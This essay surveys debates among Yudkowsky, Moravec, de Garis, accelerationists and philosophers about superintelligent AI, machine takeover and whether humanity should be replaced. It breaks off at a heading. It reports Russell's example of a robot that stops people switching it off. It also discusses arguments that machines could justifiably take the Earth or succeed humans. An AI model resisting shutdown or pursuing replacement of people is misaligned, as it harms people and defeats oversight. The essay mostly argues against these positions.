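Yudkowsky would have answered that a superintelligence makes fewer mistakes than we do. That is probably true, but it only helps if the machine is looking for moral truth and reports it honestly. One machine might have discovered that humans ought to die, a second might have reached that conclusion through a subtle error, and a third might have some other goal that uses the atoms in our bodies. All three could tell us that humans ought to die, and we could not tell them apart because, by hypothesis, we could not follow the proof.

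Few people on the list found Yudkowsky's view attractive. One member wrote in March 2000 that, on his view, if a moral Power wiped us out, that was the right thing to do, and added, "I haven't heard of anyone besides Eliezer who finds this comforting." The same member said that virtually nobody else there believed in an absolute morality and that most thought the idea was incoherent. Many people on the list, like Max More, wanted to direct their own transformation rather than obey a machine.

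Den Otter's other reply was that any Power other than yourself is unpredictable, and that you are "100% at its mercy, as you would be if God existed". He would rather have no Singularity than live under posthuman gods. He proposed moving to Mars before the trouble started and continuing the uploading research there.

Yudkowsky thought the Mars plan had practically no chance. He also thought den Otter's rule would be disastrous if other people adopted it. If each person can accept no Power but himself, only one can win, and all the others have reason to sabotage him. Den Otter would have one chance in six billion, or at most one in a hundred. If Yudkowsky had to choose between a Power and the "ravenous goo" of a nanotechnological war, he would take his "chances on the benevolence of the Power".

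When the two argued again a year later, Yudkowsky put den Otter's chance at no more than 0.1 percent. Den Otter said that 0.1 percent control was still better than none. Yudkowsky replied that den Otter wanted control only to survive, so he should give it up if that improved his chance of survival. This is hard to answer on den Otter's own terms, but most people don't want control only to survive. A slave with a kind owner may live longer than a free farmer and still have good reason to want to be free, both because the owner might change his mind and because the owner makes the decisions.

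Both men assumed that somebody would soon have complete power over everyone else. Den Otter did suggest that if people had to build an AI, they should build three to ten and let them act only by majority vote, like the computers on an airliner. Yudkowsky dismissed this as anthropomorphic. He wanted a single "Sysop", an AI that would run the solar system as an operating system runs a computer and stop anyone from violating anyone else's rights.

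Den Otter noticed a problem with Yudkowsky's Sysop. If Yudkowsky built a machine with a fixed rule against harming people, he would be assuming that he already knew harming people was wrong. Yet he had said that only a superintelligence free to reach its own conclusions could find that out. An AI that had to protect people whatever it discovered could not also be free to act on whatever it discovered.

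### How he came to reject the argument

Over the next few years, Yudkowsky gradually came to choose the kind that protects people. In September 1999, while arguing with den Otter about uploading, he pointed out that if an uploaded den Otter could keep any of his motives while becoming a Power, somebody could use the same method to build a reliably benevolent Power from scratch. He meant this as a reason to prefer AI. But if starting motives can last, the choice of motives matters enormously, and Yudkowsky could no longer leave the machine to determine its own.

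At the time, Yudkowsky was still trying to speed up the arrival of the Singularity. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) proposed an institution for this purpose, and the Singularity Institute was founded in July 2000. *The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 1999), revised in April 2001, falls halfway between his old view and his later one. He recalled having been sure that superintelligent meant super-ethical, and he still marked this "probably true". If the machines broke us up for atoms, he wrote, perhaps they would be right and we would be wrong. But he added that things had become more complicated with the invention of Friendly AI, his name for AI deliberately designed to be good for people.

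On his website, Yudkowsky now describes everything he wrote in 2002 or earlier as "completely obsolete". The same page has a short argument that contradicts *Singularity Analysis*. If you offered Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people, he would refuse it, because he doesn't want people to die and can foresee what he would do after taking it. For the same reason, a mind that can rewrite itself will tend to keep the goals it started with.

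In 1998 Yudkowsky thought a mind would eventually drop a goal that had no reasons behind it. But a mind that considers changing itself can only judge the change by what it currently wants. An AI that wants paperclips will judge deleting that goal by whether it would lead to more paperclips. It would not, so the AI keeps the goal, even though nobody can give a reason for wanting so many paperclips. The argument has limits. Gandhi might change without taking a pill, through a stroke or years of bad company. An AI that did not understand its own workings could also lose its goals by accident, but that would not mean it had discovered what truly matters.

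In 2008, he described his mistakes in a series of blog posts. In "That Tiny Note of Discord", he wrote that he had wrongly assumed that whatever is right must be supported by an argument that would convince every possible mind. He had come to think that no such argument exists, because a mind is a physical process, and for any mind that accepts an argument, someone could in principle build another that is unmoved by it. Another post, "Beyond the Reach of God", is about a universe in which nothing steps in to prevent the worst. In it, he admitted that he had once believed, without quite noticing, that the universe would not allow humanity to go extinct.

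In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, Horgan quotes Yudkowsky advising people who have made a mistake to "just say 'Oops'" and admit they were not even a little right. Yudkowsky was talking about religion, but he had treated his own early philosophy in much the same way.

### Intelligence and goals

Philosophers now call his eventual view the orthogonality thesis. In "The Superintelligent Will" (2012), Nick Bostrom wrote that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with "more or less any final goal". A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A superintelligence could therefore devote itself to curing diseases or to counting grains of sand, and more intelligence would only make it better at the task.

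Bostrom had long held the view that Yudkowsky later adopted. In February 1999, Yudkowsky argued on the Extropians' list against Bostrom's picture of superintelligences that kept whatever goals they started with. He called an absolutely constant goal system "a chimera" and said that an AI did not need initial goals at all.

Bostrom's thesis is about which minds are possible and doesn't predict which ones people will build. It also doesn't imply that a machine with a silly goal would be harmless. In an article for Scientific American, the computer scientist Stuart Russell considers a robot whose only instruction is to fetch coffee. Even without a survival instinct or a view about the meaning of life, the robot has a strong reason to stop anyone from switching it off, because it can't fetch the coffee when it is off.

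If a superintelligence will not find good goals on its own, somebody has to choose its goals. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed that it should try to do what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster" and were more like the people we wish we were. He still hoped a wiser mind would see further than we do, but that mind would now start from human wishes. The machine was not supposed to produce a result that humans would hate however much they learned.

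"Value is Fragile", from January 2009, nearly reverses everything he had written in 1998. He argued that a future without a detailed and reliable inheritance from human values would contain almost nothing of worth. In one of his examples, a mind has every human value except boredom, the dislike of repetition. It might work out the single best experience available and then repeat it until the stars went out. Losing that one value would remove most of what we hope for in the future.

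He expected readers to call this parochial. He answered that he had no objection to a galaxy full of strange beings whose pleasures he could not understand. He feared a galaxy in which nobody felt any pleasure, because some process was filling it with paperclips or something equally dull.

The boredom example shows that losing one value can ruin a future, but not that every such loss would. Our descendants might do well without the human taste for gossip, for example. Some people also think that advanced minds would have more in common with us than Yudkowsky allows. *Varieties of doom*, an essay on LessWrong, the forum he founded, suggests that human intelligence grew out of cooperation, both between the parts of a brain and between people, and that a superintelligence might work in a similar way. The essay concedes that this guarantees nothing, since humans are not always nice to each other.

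### What a moral realist can still say

Yudkowsky's change of mind does not refute moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. Derek Parfit, who defended that view, imagined a man who cares about his future pain in the ordinary way except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache next Monday. He knows the facts, makes no logical error and pursues his goals efficiently, yet he seems irrational. If he is, reason involves more than finding means to ends, and a superintelligence that wanted only to count sand would be failing at some part of reasoning.

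A realist can add that people have already corrected some of their moral beliefs by reasoning. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argued in 2014 that evolution is unlikely to have led us to give a stranger's good the same weight as our own, so people who accept this principle have probably reached it by reasoning. Machines now prove theorems that nobody taught them, and perhaps they will also discover moral truths that nobody taught them.

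This view is respectable and may be right, but it doesn't make a superintelligence safe. Bostrom noted that a machine could be excellent at planning while lacking whatever ability reveals moral truth. Refusing to call such a machine fully rational would not stop it from taking the atoms we are made of. People also don't always do what they see is right, as when they walk past a charity collecting tin. David Chalmers took seriously the idea that reason might constrain what an intelligent being wants, but he still concluded that we must build the right values into the first AIs, according to the LessWrong Wiki.

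The realist's best answer is to deliberately build a machine designed to find out what is right and then do it. This preserves much of the young Yudkowsky's hope without requiring every intelligent machine to become good on its own. Bostrom discussed the idea in *Superintelligence* (2014) and saw that it would still face den Otter's problem. If pleasure turned out to be all that matters morally, the machine might turn us and everything else into whatever material experiences the most pleasure per gram. He suggested that we might prefer a machine that does what we would want, as long as that is morally permissible.

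But realism also supports concern for human welfare more than Yudkowsky supposed. If there are moral truths, our firmest moral convictions are some of the best evidence we have about them, and few are firmer than the conviction that it would be wrong to kill eight billion people who want to live. He distrusted such convictions because evolution and upbringing had produced them, but evolution also produced our ability to do arithmetic, which we trust. One reply is that ancestors who miscounted predators were less likely to survive, while those with false moral beliefs may have done very well. But if that is a reason to reject our moral convictions, it is also a reason to reject the conviction that we ought to serve the ultimate good, which Yudkowsky's argument depended on.

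A realist also has no special reason to hurry. If it is true that cruelty is wrong, it will still be true in fifty years. Unless even a short delay would have very bad long-term effects, it makes sense to take the time to build a machine that can recognize such truths and will act on them.

### His position today

In September 2025 Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares, the president of the institute that grew out of the Singularity Institute. They argue that developers cannot choose the goals AI systems end up with, because they train the systems instead of designing them piece by piece. They conclude that a superintelligence made by anything like present methods would have goals nobody intended and would kill everyone in pursuing them. They call for an international agreement to stop anyone from building one. In 2026 Yudkowsky is probably the best-known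 advocate of such a ban, thirty years after he told the Extropians to get to the Singularity as fast as possible.

He has kept more of his early outlook than this suggests. He still thinks superhuman minds are possible and could be wonderful. One of his hopes for a halt is that people would use the time to make humans more intelligent, so that somebody might work out how to give a machine good goals. He no longer believes the machine would work this out for us.

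His old argument still has supporters. In *what does eliezer yudkowsky think of the meaning of life now*, a LessWrong discussion, one participant finds it very logical, and another thinks that Yudkowsky "simply became irrational, and let emotions guide his logic". But Fabulich raised a logical objection to the argument in 1999, when he pointed out that something can matter to us without mattering to every possible mind.

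## The long view and the people alive during the transition

The young Yudkowsky was willing to let everyone die if a wiser mind found a good reason, but Moravec once suggested that no reason was needed, because people's lives would not matter in the long run. In *Escape Velocity* (1996), a book about the computer subcultures of the time, the cultural critic Mark Dery reports that Moravec compared people to a rocket stage that falls away once it has done its work. Moravec told him that misery, dreadful deaths and failure were as old as life itself, and that what mattered in the end was the result.

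Nothing he said to Platt goes this far. The remark is about suffering and death, not just whether humans will exist in the distant future. If he meant it, anything that happened to the people alive when the machines took over would be excusable because of the long-run outcome.

A spent rocket stage can be dropped into the sea because engineers built it only to lift the stages above it, but people weren't built for such a purpose. A woman who runs a bakery and brings up two children may help pay for the research that leads to superintelligence, but she has her own reasons for running the bakery, and they still hold after the research is finished.

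An interviewer in *Hans Moravec* asked Moravec whether people would "bow out when we can no longer contribute" or fight. The question presupposes that people are there to contribute. Moravec had just compared the change from DNA to a better medium with the change from vinyl records to compact discs, and said that the tune mattered, not the platter. But people in this comparison are the listeners as well as the records.

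When Moravec assured Platt in 1995 that people would get used to the change, he was being careless rather than harsh. People get used to most things, including prison, but that doesn't show that anyone had the right to impose them. The wealth he promised is a good answer to the fear of poverty, but it doesn't address the fear that machines will take the Earth. Moravec was then trying to sell a manuscript in which Platt found the phrase "Earth's small-minded biological natives".

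### Retirement from birth

Moravec had nonetheless thought carefully about how these natives would live. He explained his plan to the artist Dike Blair in *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, shortly before Platt's visit. Too few American workers were supporting too many retired people, he said, so the government would have to top up Social Security from general revenue, which includes taxes on companies. It could then gradually lower the retirement age as automation pushed each age group out of work, until people retired at birth and robot-run industries supported the whole human race.

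He called this redistribution and favoured it "despite my free-market reflexes". In the early industrial revolution, he told Blair, factory owners did very well while workers did terribly, until unions spread the benefits by spreading the work. He thought this remedy had stopped working, since there is no point in sharing out work that machines do better.

Moravec expected poor countries to live on taxes too. He wanted international rules, perhaps run by a body like the United Nations or the World Bank, that would make a robot company pay the people of any country where it settled. Part of the payment could come as hand-held teaching machines and later as robot tutors. The education would bring people into the world community, though they would not need it for jobs. He pointed to Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates as countries whose income already came from something other than their people's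 labour, and where "almost everybody is rich".

Moravec's example is less comforting than he supposed. Most people in both countries are foreign workers, who have no vote and get little of the oil money. When a country's wealth doesn't depend on the work of the people living there, their share depends on their political power. A population retired from birth couldn't strike, as factory workers could, so it would rely entirely on its votes and on the machines' built-in laws, which he admitted were unstable.

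Still, these proposals suggest that he cared whether people starved. He told Platt that most people would starve if anyone tried to reverse the growth of technology. He also felt some pity for modern workers, whose Stone Age brains have to master unnatural tasks "like animals who have been forced to learn circus tricks". He didn't drive, because controlling so much dangerous mass made him uneasy.

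All this can be reconciled with the rocket stage. Moravec seems to have wanted people to be comfortable for as long as they lasted, without minding much how long that was. This would also explain why he could tell Platt so cheerfully that he didn't consider the outcome a demise. He was thinking of the line of descent, which would go on, and not of the people alive when the human part of it ended.

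### What is left over

If only what remains in the long run counts, the machines that replace us don't count either, because other machines will replace them, as Moravec expected. In May 2000, Hanson sent the Extropians a passage he especially liked, in which Moravec wrote that long-run survival requires "change in directions not of your own choosing", since competitors and predators keep improving. The book manuscript that Blair excerpts describes an expanding bubble of pure computation that absorbs everything in its path, including the starships of the first posthumans to leave Earth.

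If humanity is a rocket stage because its successors will leave it behind, those successors are a stage too, since others will leave them behind in turn. The stages of a real rocket are worth discarding for the sake of the satellite or crew they carry, but Moravec's rocket carries only more stages. If only what lasts matters, no generation in an endless series matters, because each is left behind. If the series ends, perhaps because the last stars burn out, the final generation doesn't matter either, because nothing remains of it.

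Knowledge is worth having because someone understands it, enjoys it or uses it to cure a disease. A defender could say that knowledge itself is what matters, because each generation passes it on to the next. But if the people who understood, enjoyed or used it in 1995 don't count because they will be gone, the people who do so in the year 3000 won't count either.

The Russian writer Alexander Herzen raised much the same objection to the revolutionaries of his day in *From the Other Shore*, around 1850. He asked whether they wanted to turn living people into caryatids, the carved women that hold up buildings, so that others could one day dance on the floor above. He wrote that an infinitely distant goal is a trap, and that people who work towards something should at least get their wages or some pleasure from the work.

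In "The Absurd" (1971), the philosopher Thomas Nagel considered the common claim that nothing we do now will matter in a million years. He replied that if that is true, then by the same reasoning nothing that will be the case in a million years matters now, including the fact that what we do now won't matter then. A mother in the city of Ur four thousand years ago might have sat up all night with a feverish child. Nobody remembers either of them, and perhaps nothing today would be different if she had gone to bed, but it was still better for the child that she stayed.

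Someone who takes the long view can accept that present lives count and still give them little weight, because the present is so short. If the machines' civilization lasts a billion years and the transition takes a century, the transition occupies one ten-millionth of the whole, and whatever people suffer during it will look tiny beside the total.

This view is more sensible, but it doesn't support indifference, because the size of the future doesn't show that hurting people now would improve it. If a gentle change and a brutal one lead to the same billion-year future, the gentle one is better by the amount of suffering it avoids. To justify the brutal one, someone has to show that the brutality makes the future better. Moravec never tried to, and his pension scheme suggests that he didn't believe it.

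A very long future is also a reason to go slowly. Suppose that waiting a century would raise the chance of a good billion years by one percentage point. The delay would lose a hundred years, but the better odds would add ten million years in expectation. Nick Bostrom made a similar calculation in "Astronomical Waste" (2003) and concluded that, for a utilitarian, cutting the risk of existential catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. Anyone impatient to get to the machines therefore can't consistently claim to care only about the long run.

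### Cosmists and the will of the universe

Hugo de Garis, an Australian-born researcher who built artificial neural networks in Japan, openly accepted the brutal version of the long view. In *The Artilect War* (2005), he predicted that humanity would become able to build "artilects", artificial intellects trillions of times more capable than a human brain, and would split over whether to do so. The "Cosmists" would build them as a kind of religious duty, even though the artilects might exterminate us. The "Terrans" would consider that risk intolerable and go to war to stop them. De Garis extrapolated from the death tolls of major wars since Napoleon to a war fought with late twenty-first-century weapons, and predicted billions of deaths.

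De Garis admitted to being torn, but said he was a Cosmist at heart. Cosmists openly accept the risk of human extinction because they think a godlike being is worth so much more than a human. Moravec hoped that people would come to love their robots, while de Garis expected a large part of humanity to oppose building godlike machines, and to kill to prevent it. Expecting a project to cause a war that kills billions of people is a very good reason not to start it. De Garis tended to treat the war as a tragedy that was coming anyway, although the Cosmists could have avoided it by not building the machines.

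Effective accelerationism, usually written "e/acc", began online in 2022 and appealed to physics rather than gods. Its best-known founder, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, at first wrote under the name Beff Jezos. An early statement of its principles speaks of following the "will of the universe", which it takes to favour civilizations that capture and use ever more energy, and declares no special loyalty to biological life. It draws on the physicist Jeremy England's argument that matter driven by an outside source of energy tends to arrange itself to absorb and dissipate more of that energy.

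England's theory may help to explain how life began, but it doesn't establish what anyone should do. A forest fire dissipates energy far faster than the forest does, but nobody considers this a reason to start one. If the universe will move in a certain direction whatever we do, we don't need to help it along, and if the outcome depends on us, we can ask whether we want to bring it about. The Victorian biologist T. H. Huxley, who had defended Darwin's theory, called the struggle that produced us "the cosmic process" and argued in 1893 that ethical progress consists in combating it rather than imitating it.

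Most people who called themselves accelerationists were probably not indifferent to human welfare. Verdon has said that faster growth is the best way for civilization to flourish. In his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen, who was sympathetic to the movement, argued that slowing AI down would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented. That argument assumes that human lives matter, and it fails if AI kills more people than it saves. Accelerationists can't defend it by appealing to the universe's supposed will to dissipate energy, because wanting to save lives gives no one a reason to care how much energy is dissipated.

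People were presenting human projects as natural long before e/acc. In *Wild Nature*, Dery (1996) collected examples from the business writing of the 1990s, including a consultant who argued that capitalism is not an "ism" but a naturally occurring phenomenon. Dery called this "camouflaging the man-made as the god-given". He added in a note that he was not denying the second law of thermodynamics, only advising caution about those who presume to speak for nature. His criticism also seems to fit e/acc, which appeared a quarter of a century later.

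He also noticed that the technology enthusiasts shared the habit with Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who wanted to destroy industrial society and return people to "Wild Nature". Kaczynski mailed bombs to scientists and others, killing three people, for a future in which he thought people would be free. Kaczynski and de Garis's Cosmists would have hated each other's futures, but both were willing to sacrifice the lives of people who had not agreed.

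In *One Half a Manifesto* (2000), Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, identified a similar belief in destiny among his colleagues. He gave the name "cybernetic totalism" to a set of beliefs he kept meeting among computer scientists: that people are nothing but patterns of information, that subjective experience is an illusion or a side effect, that something like Darwin's theory explains all creativity, and that computers will soon overwhelm everything else, perhaps around 2020. He thought this outlook "shares with some of history's worst ideologies a doctrine of historical predestination". He warned that it could cause suffering for millions if it became built into the software that runs society.

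Lanier was badly wrong to call artificial intelligence an intellectual mistake and to say that humans had given no evidence of being able to write the software it would need, but his worry about human welfare doesn't depend on either claim. Someone who believes that experience is a side effect can easily believe that pain is one too, and will then see little to regret in a painful transition. Lanier also described a harm that was already happening. He wrote that people were taking out loans they didn't need in order to improve the credit ratings that crude programs calculated for them. They were changing their behavior to suit the programs and then believing that the programs understood them.

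He asked readers to imagine a "circle of empathy" that each of us draws around the beings we treat as approximate equals. He left computers outside his own circle and admitted that this was ultimately a matter of faith. Others may reasonably draw a wider one. But the case for indifference to human welfare depends on removing people from the circle, and including machines doesn't require that.

### Who pays for the journey

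Dery's main complaint about Moravec and the others was political. Hollinger (1997), in *The Technobody and its Discontents*, quotes him calling their visions of a "cyber-Rapture" a "fatal seduction" that distracts us from damage to nature and from the widening gap between a technical elite and "the minimum-wage masses". Lovink's interview *Building a Progressive, Pragmatic Futurism* (1996) includes the phrase "a theology of the ejector seat", and in it Dery says people should discuss technology in "the noisy, dirty here and now". In *Countering cyber desire*, a review of Dery's book, Conomos singles out its attack on the "technocratic elitism" of Moravec's ideas.

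The charge of distraction is only half fair to Moravec, because he had a plan for the unemployed and for poor countries. Dery did not have much of one. Clarke (1996), in *Roger Clarke's Book Review of 'Escape Velocity'*, complained that Dery kept raising the right questions, such as how the changes would affect the poor and elderly of South Central Los Angeles, without answering them.

Calling a forecast a distraction also doesn't show that it is false. It was reasonable in 1996 to think that low wages deserved more attention than robot evolution, but that is less obvious now because the machines themselves threaten wages. *Robot Rights?* (2020) renews Dery's complaint while avoiding this difficulty. It argues that debates about whether we might oppress robots draw attention away from how powerful people already use AI to oppress other people. This harm comes from machines that already exist,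 so nobody has to choose between caring about the present and caring about AI.

Dery's question about the elderly of Los Angeles is a good one, even if his forecast was no better than anyone else's. Moravec told him that unhappy lives were an old story, and they have always been common, but the people who will have them during the transition are mostly not the people who build the robots. Bendle (2002), in *Teleportation, Cyborgs and the Posthuman Ideology*, noticed that posthumanists often write that "we" will soon overcome death when they are speaking for a small, affluent minority. Millions of people were then dying of AIDS without affordable treatment, and he suspected that they would view what technology was about to do for "us" differently.

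Bendle was criticizing Max More, who wanted people to live longer and did not ask them to make way for anything. His criticism applies more strongly to the comparison of humanity to a rocket stage. A well-paid roboticist may say that his own unhappiness is a small sacrifice for the future, but he has less right to say so about the unhappiness of a laid-off cleaner who has never heard of him.

### What buying a robot agrees to

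Moravec's answer to this was consumer choice. He told Platt that if you liked your housecleaning robot, you could upgrade to one that learns, and then to one that says it is conscious, talks like a really nice person and has only your interests at heart. The fourth version would add intelligence and explain why something you want to do isn't what you should do, "because it loves you".

Each of these purchases could be voluntary, but the buyer only accepts a machine's help with housework, or its company, and does not agree that machines should one day have the Earth. Similarly, a couple who bought their first car in 1950 to drive to the seaside did not consent to climate change for themselves or their grandchildren.

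Many people would be displaced without ever buying a robot. If ninety households in a hundred buy robots and the robots' descendants eventually take over, they also displace the ten households that refused. None of the ninety could have prevented this by refusing, since one sale makes no difference to the result, so buying a robot is a poor way of consenting to the takeover.

The choice also becomes less free as the products improve. People can't turn down advice as easily as a vacuum cleaner when it comes from a machine that is cleverer than they are, knows what moves them, and seems to love them, especially if the advice is about whether to trust such machines with more power.

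Governments sometimes impose large changes on people who object. A state that builds a dam may move a village, and most of us accept this if a legislature has voted for it, the villagers can go to court, and they get decent houses elsewhere. Moravec's wealthy retirement is a bit like the decent houses. But the state is not allowed to drown the villagers, however many people downstream want electricity. In Moravec's scenario, people vote on the tax rate until the last step, when machines that nobody controls return to take the planet, and no legislature votes on that.

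Those born later would have even less say. In a 1748 essay, David Hume argued that people do not consent to a government just by remaining in the country, any more than a man consents to a captain's authority by staying on a ship when he was carried aboard asleep and can leave only by jumping into the sea. A child born in 2090 into a world run by machines would be in the same position, and her grandparents' purchases would not count as her consent.

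Moravec's bubble of computation would absorb beings without warning, because it travels as fast as any warning could. In Blair's excerpt, they may go on living "as if nothing had happened", more secure than before because they are now memories in a mind that values them. That existence might be pleasant, but they would not have agreed to it. We would take away a surgeon's licence for altering a sleeping patient without asking him, even if she did it for his own good and he woke up feeling well. Platt himself had written a novel, *The Silicon Man*, about a man uploaded against his will, who realizes that he will never hold his wife and child again. Dery told Lovink that the scene still haunted him.

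Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, heard the same reply as Moravec's from his friend Danny Hillis, a designer of very fast computers. In "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", published in *Wired* in April 2000, Joy described asking Hillis about a future in which humans merge with robots. Hillis said the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. This did not reassure Joy, who had been reading Moravec's latest book. It compared humans facing superior robots in a free market to the marsupials of South America, most of which died out after better competitors arrived from the north.

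Joy accepted much of the forecast. He thought that computers could be powerful enough by about 2030 to make a robot species possible, and he feared that robots, engineered organisms and nanotechnology would all be able to copy themselves. He concluded that people should give up research into the most dangerous technologies, a policy he called relinquishment. He knew it would be very hard to enforce, since it would need inspections more intrusive than those for nuclear weapons. Joy was horrified by a future close to the one Moravec described, so the forecast alone can't explain why Moravec was cheerful.

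### Weizenbaum's objection

Platt reports that Joseph Weizenbaum compared *Mind Children* with *Mein Kampf*, but doesn't give Weizenbaum's reasons. Weizenbaum, who was born into a Jewish family in Berlin and left Germany as a boy in 1936, did not make the comparison lightly. It would have a point if he meant the idea that ordinary lives may give way to a higher type of being. The rocket stage image comes uncomfortably close to that idea.

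His own book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) suggests what troubled him. He had become famous for ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions. He was alarmed when users confided in it and some psychiatrists wanted to use programs like it for treatment. He came to think that computers ought not to do some things, whether or not they can. He objected to using them to replace people in work that requires respect, understanding and love, and to wiring them into an animal's brain, a proposal he called "obscene".

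Moravec's fourth-generation robot is supposed to love its owner. He also suggested to Platt that surgeons might cut the nerve bundle joining the two halves of a volunteer's brain and put a computer in between. The computer would monitor the signals between the two halves until it could decode them, then start to insert its own ideas and "friendly advice".

Disgust is an unreliable guide here. Many people found heart transplants disgusting until they needed one, and a volunteer who understands the risks may be entitled to let a surgeon operate. Weizenbaum's deeper worry was what happens to people who come to see themselves and each other as machines for processing information. You can discard a machine without wronging it once another performs its function better. If Moravec had thought of the people alive during the transition as more like his wife and stepchildren than like components, he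 would probably have chosen a different comparison when he talked to Dery.

### What nearly every moral theory condemns

Philosophers disagree a great deal about human extinction, but Torres points out that they agree it would be very bad if people suffered or died against their will in the process. Torres calls this the consensus view, and it concerns going extinct, not the later state of being extinct.

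Even philosophers who would welcome the end of humanity usually accept the consensus view. David Benatar, a South African philosopher, argues that coming into existence is always a harm and that it would be better if people stopped having children. But he thinks that killing people who already exist would wrong them, because they have an interest in continuing to live.

The followers of Epicurus are a partial exception. Epicurus taught that death is nothing to us because we no longer exist once it comes. An Epicurean might therefore see no harm in a takeover as "swift and painless" as the one Moravec promised Platt. But even an Epicurean would object to a takeover that involved pain or fear, and few people can believe that death is harmless when they consider actual cases. Poisoning a healthy man in his sleep is still treated as murder, even if he felt nothing.

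The consensus view is a claim about what is bad, but a bad thing can still be worth doing if enough good comes of it. Vaccination, for example, is worth the pain it causes. A strict utilitarian could agree that the deaths of eight billion people would be a catastrophe but argue that a sufficiently wonderful machine civilization would outweigh it. Most defenders of individual rights would answer that nobody may kill innocent people to increase the total good, just as a surgeon may not kill one healthy patient to save five others with the patient's organs.

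The utilitarian and the defender of rights would disagree about what to do, but neither could be indifferent to what happens to people during the transition. The utilitarian counts all eight billion lives and has to show that something else outweighs them.

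## Whether better successors would make up for the loss of humanity

Replacing humanity with machines is easiest to defend if it harms nobody. Suppose people gradually stop having children because they would rather bring up artificial ones. Everyone now alive grows old in comfort, and the last human dies in her sleep a century or two from now. The successors are conscious, kind and much happier than we were, and their civilization lasts for millions of years. Nobody has killed or coerced anyone, so anyone who still objects has to explain what is bad about a world with these successors and without us.

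### Shiller's argument for stepping aside

Derek Shiller (2017), in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, argues that humanity should aim for roughly this ending. His reasoning has four premises:

1. We will be able to build artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way we wish. They could be conscious, fall in love and write novels.
2. It will be comparatively easy to leave out our own defects, such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nobody can satisfy.
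3. If we can make later generations much better off while giving up comparatively little, we ought to, even if our choice changes who will exist.
4. The land, energy and materials that support human lives could support better artificial ones.

Once all this is possible, he concludes, we should bring about the end of the human race and give its resources to artificial successors. He rules out force and suicide. Instead, each generation could be smaller than the last, and the final humans would have their artificial descendants for company. He leaves open whether we would be obliged to do this, and allows that people may have a right to keep having human children. He says only that replacing ourselves would be the "good and decent thing" for our species to do.

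The first two premises are forecasts, and Yudkowsky and Soares would reject the second because they think developers cannot choose what their machines will be like. The third is the argument's central moral claim, which Shiller defends with the example of climate change. Suppose we burn a great deal of coal because it is cheap, and people in 2200 live with floods and failed harvests as a result. A cleaner policy would have changed who met whom and when they had children, so entirely different people would have been alive in 2200. The flood victims can't complain that the coal made them worse off, because without it they would never have existed. Yet most of us think burning it would be wrong. We therefore seem to have a duty to prefer a better-off future population to a worse-off one, whoever belongs to it. If we may not choose a worse-off population for a small gain, Shiller sees no good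 reason why we may turn down a better-off one to avoid a small loss.

One possible reason is that the flood victims have a miserable time, whereas a human child born in 2200 could have a good life, though not the best life anyone could have made from the same materials. Perhaps we owe our descendants decent lives and not the best possible ones, in which case burning the coal would be wrong but having the child would be permissible. But that can't be the whole truth, because if a cheap pill would spare every later generation from migraine, we would have a reason to hand it out, even though people with migraine can live decently. Shiller has probably shown that we have some reason to prefer happier descendants, but not how much that reason weighs against others.

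He also considers improving human beings instead of replacing them, but objects that our bodies were not designed for easy repair, so starting afresh would probably be simpler, and that even perfected people would need food and a good deal of space. The second objection implies that even people with flawless lives should have no human successors, because machines could use the resources they need more efficiently.

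### What the total view recommends

On the total view of welfare, one outcome is better than another if and only if it contains more total welfare, summed across everyone and all of time. It doesn't matter who has the welfare or how many lives share it. Shiller does not commit himself to this view, but it is the strongest support for his conclusion.

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, give several reasons to expect artificial minds to get more welfare than humans from the same resources. One is that evolution limited our capacity for pleasure. An animal that stays in a fire for a few moments may lose every chance of reproducing, while no single meal improves its chances nearly as much, so intense pain was more useful to our ancestors than intense pleasure. Boredom also reduces the pleasures we do have. Designers could build artificial minds without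 these limits.

Another reason is that artificial minds may need less energy than people. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy needed to sustain one person for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 months of life instead of one. The table applies this ratio to the resources that now support eight billion people and, for illustration, counts a year of artificial life as twice as good as a year of human life.

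| Who gets the resources | Number alive | Welfare per life, per year | Total welfare per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 8 billion | 1 | 8 billion |
| Artificial minds | 960 billion | 2 | 1,920 billion |

The artificial population has 240 times as much welfare. Small changes to the assumptions will not reverse this result, so anyone who accepts the total view and thinks such minds are possible has to take replacement seriously.

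But the total view also implies that we should accept replacements that hardly anyone would call better. If each artificial life were only a hundredth as good as a human one, the total would be 9.6 billion, still more than our 8 billion, so the view implies that we should make way for a vast number of beings whose lives were barely worth living. Derek Parfit called a conclusion of this kind repugnant. Or suppose the artificial lives are as good as the table assumes, but there is only a 1 percent chance that the machines are conscious. Their expected welfare is then 19.2 billion, so on the total view we should still replace everyone, despite a 99 percent chance of leaving a world in which nobody feels anything.

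Some people prefer to judge a population by its average welfare. This avoids the crowd of barely happy machines, but the replacement in the table still counts as better, since it raises the average from one to two. Toby Handfield observes in *A good exit* that judging by the average also has absurd results elsewhere. If ten people each have a welfare of 100, adding one person in torment at −10 lowers the average to 90, while adding twenty people with pleasant lives at 50 lowers it to about 67. On the average view, it is therefore better to add the person in torment.

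Most of the artificial minds' advantage in the table comes from how many of them there are. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Shulman and Bostrom seem to conflate the claim that one digital mind could benefit more than one human with the claim that digital minds could collectively outweigh humans because there would be so many of them. In a choice between saving one human and saving one of the artificial minds in the table, the artificial mind's advantage would be two to one. It reaches 240 to one only if one adds up the value of separate lives.

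### If the outcome is worse for nobody

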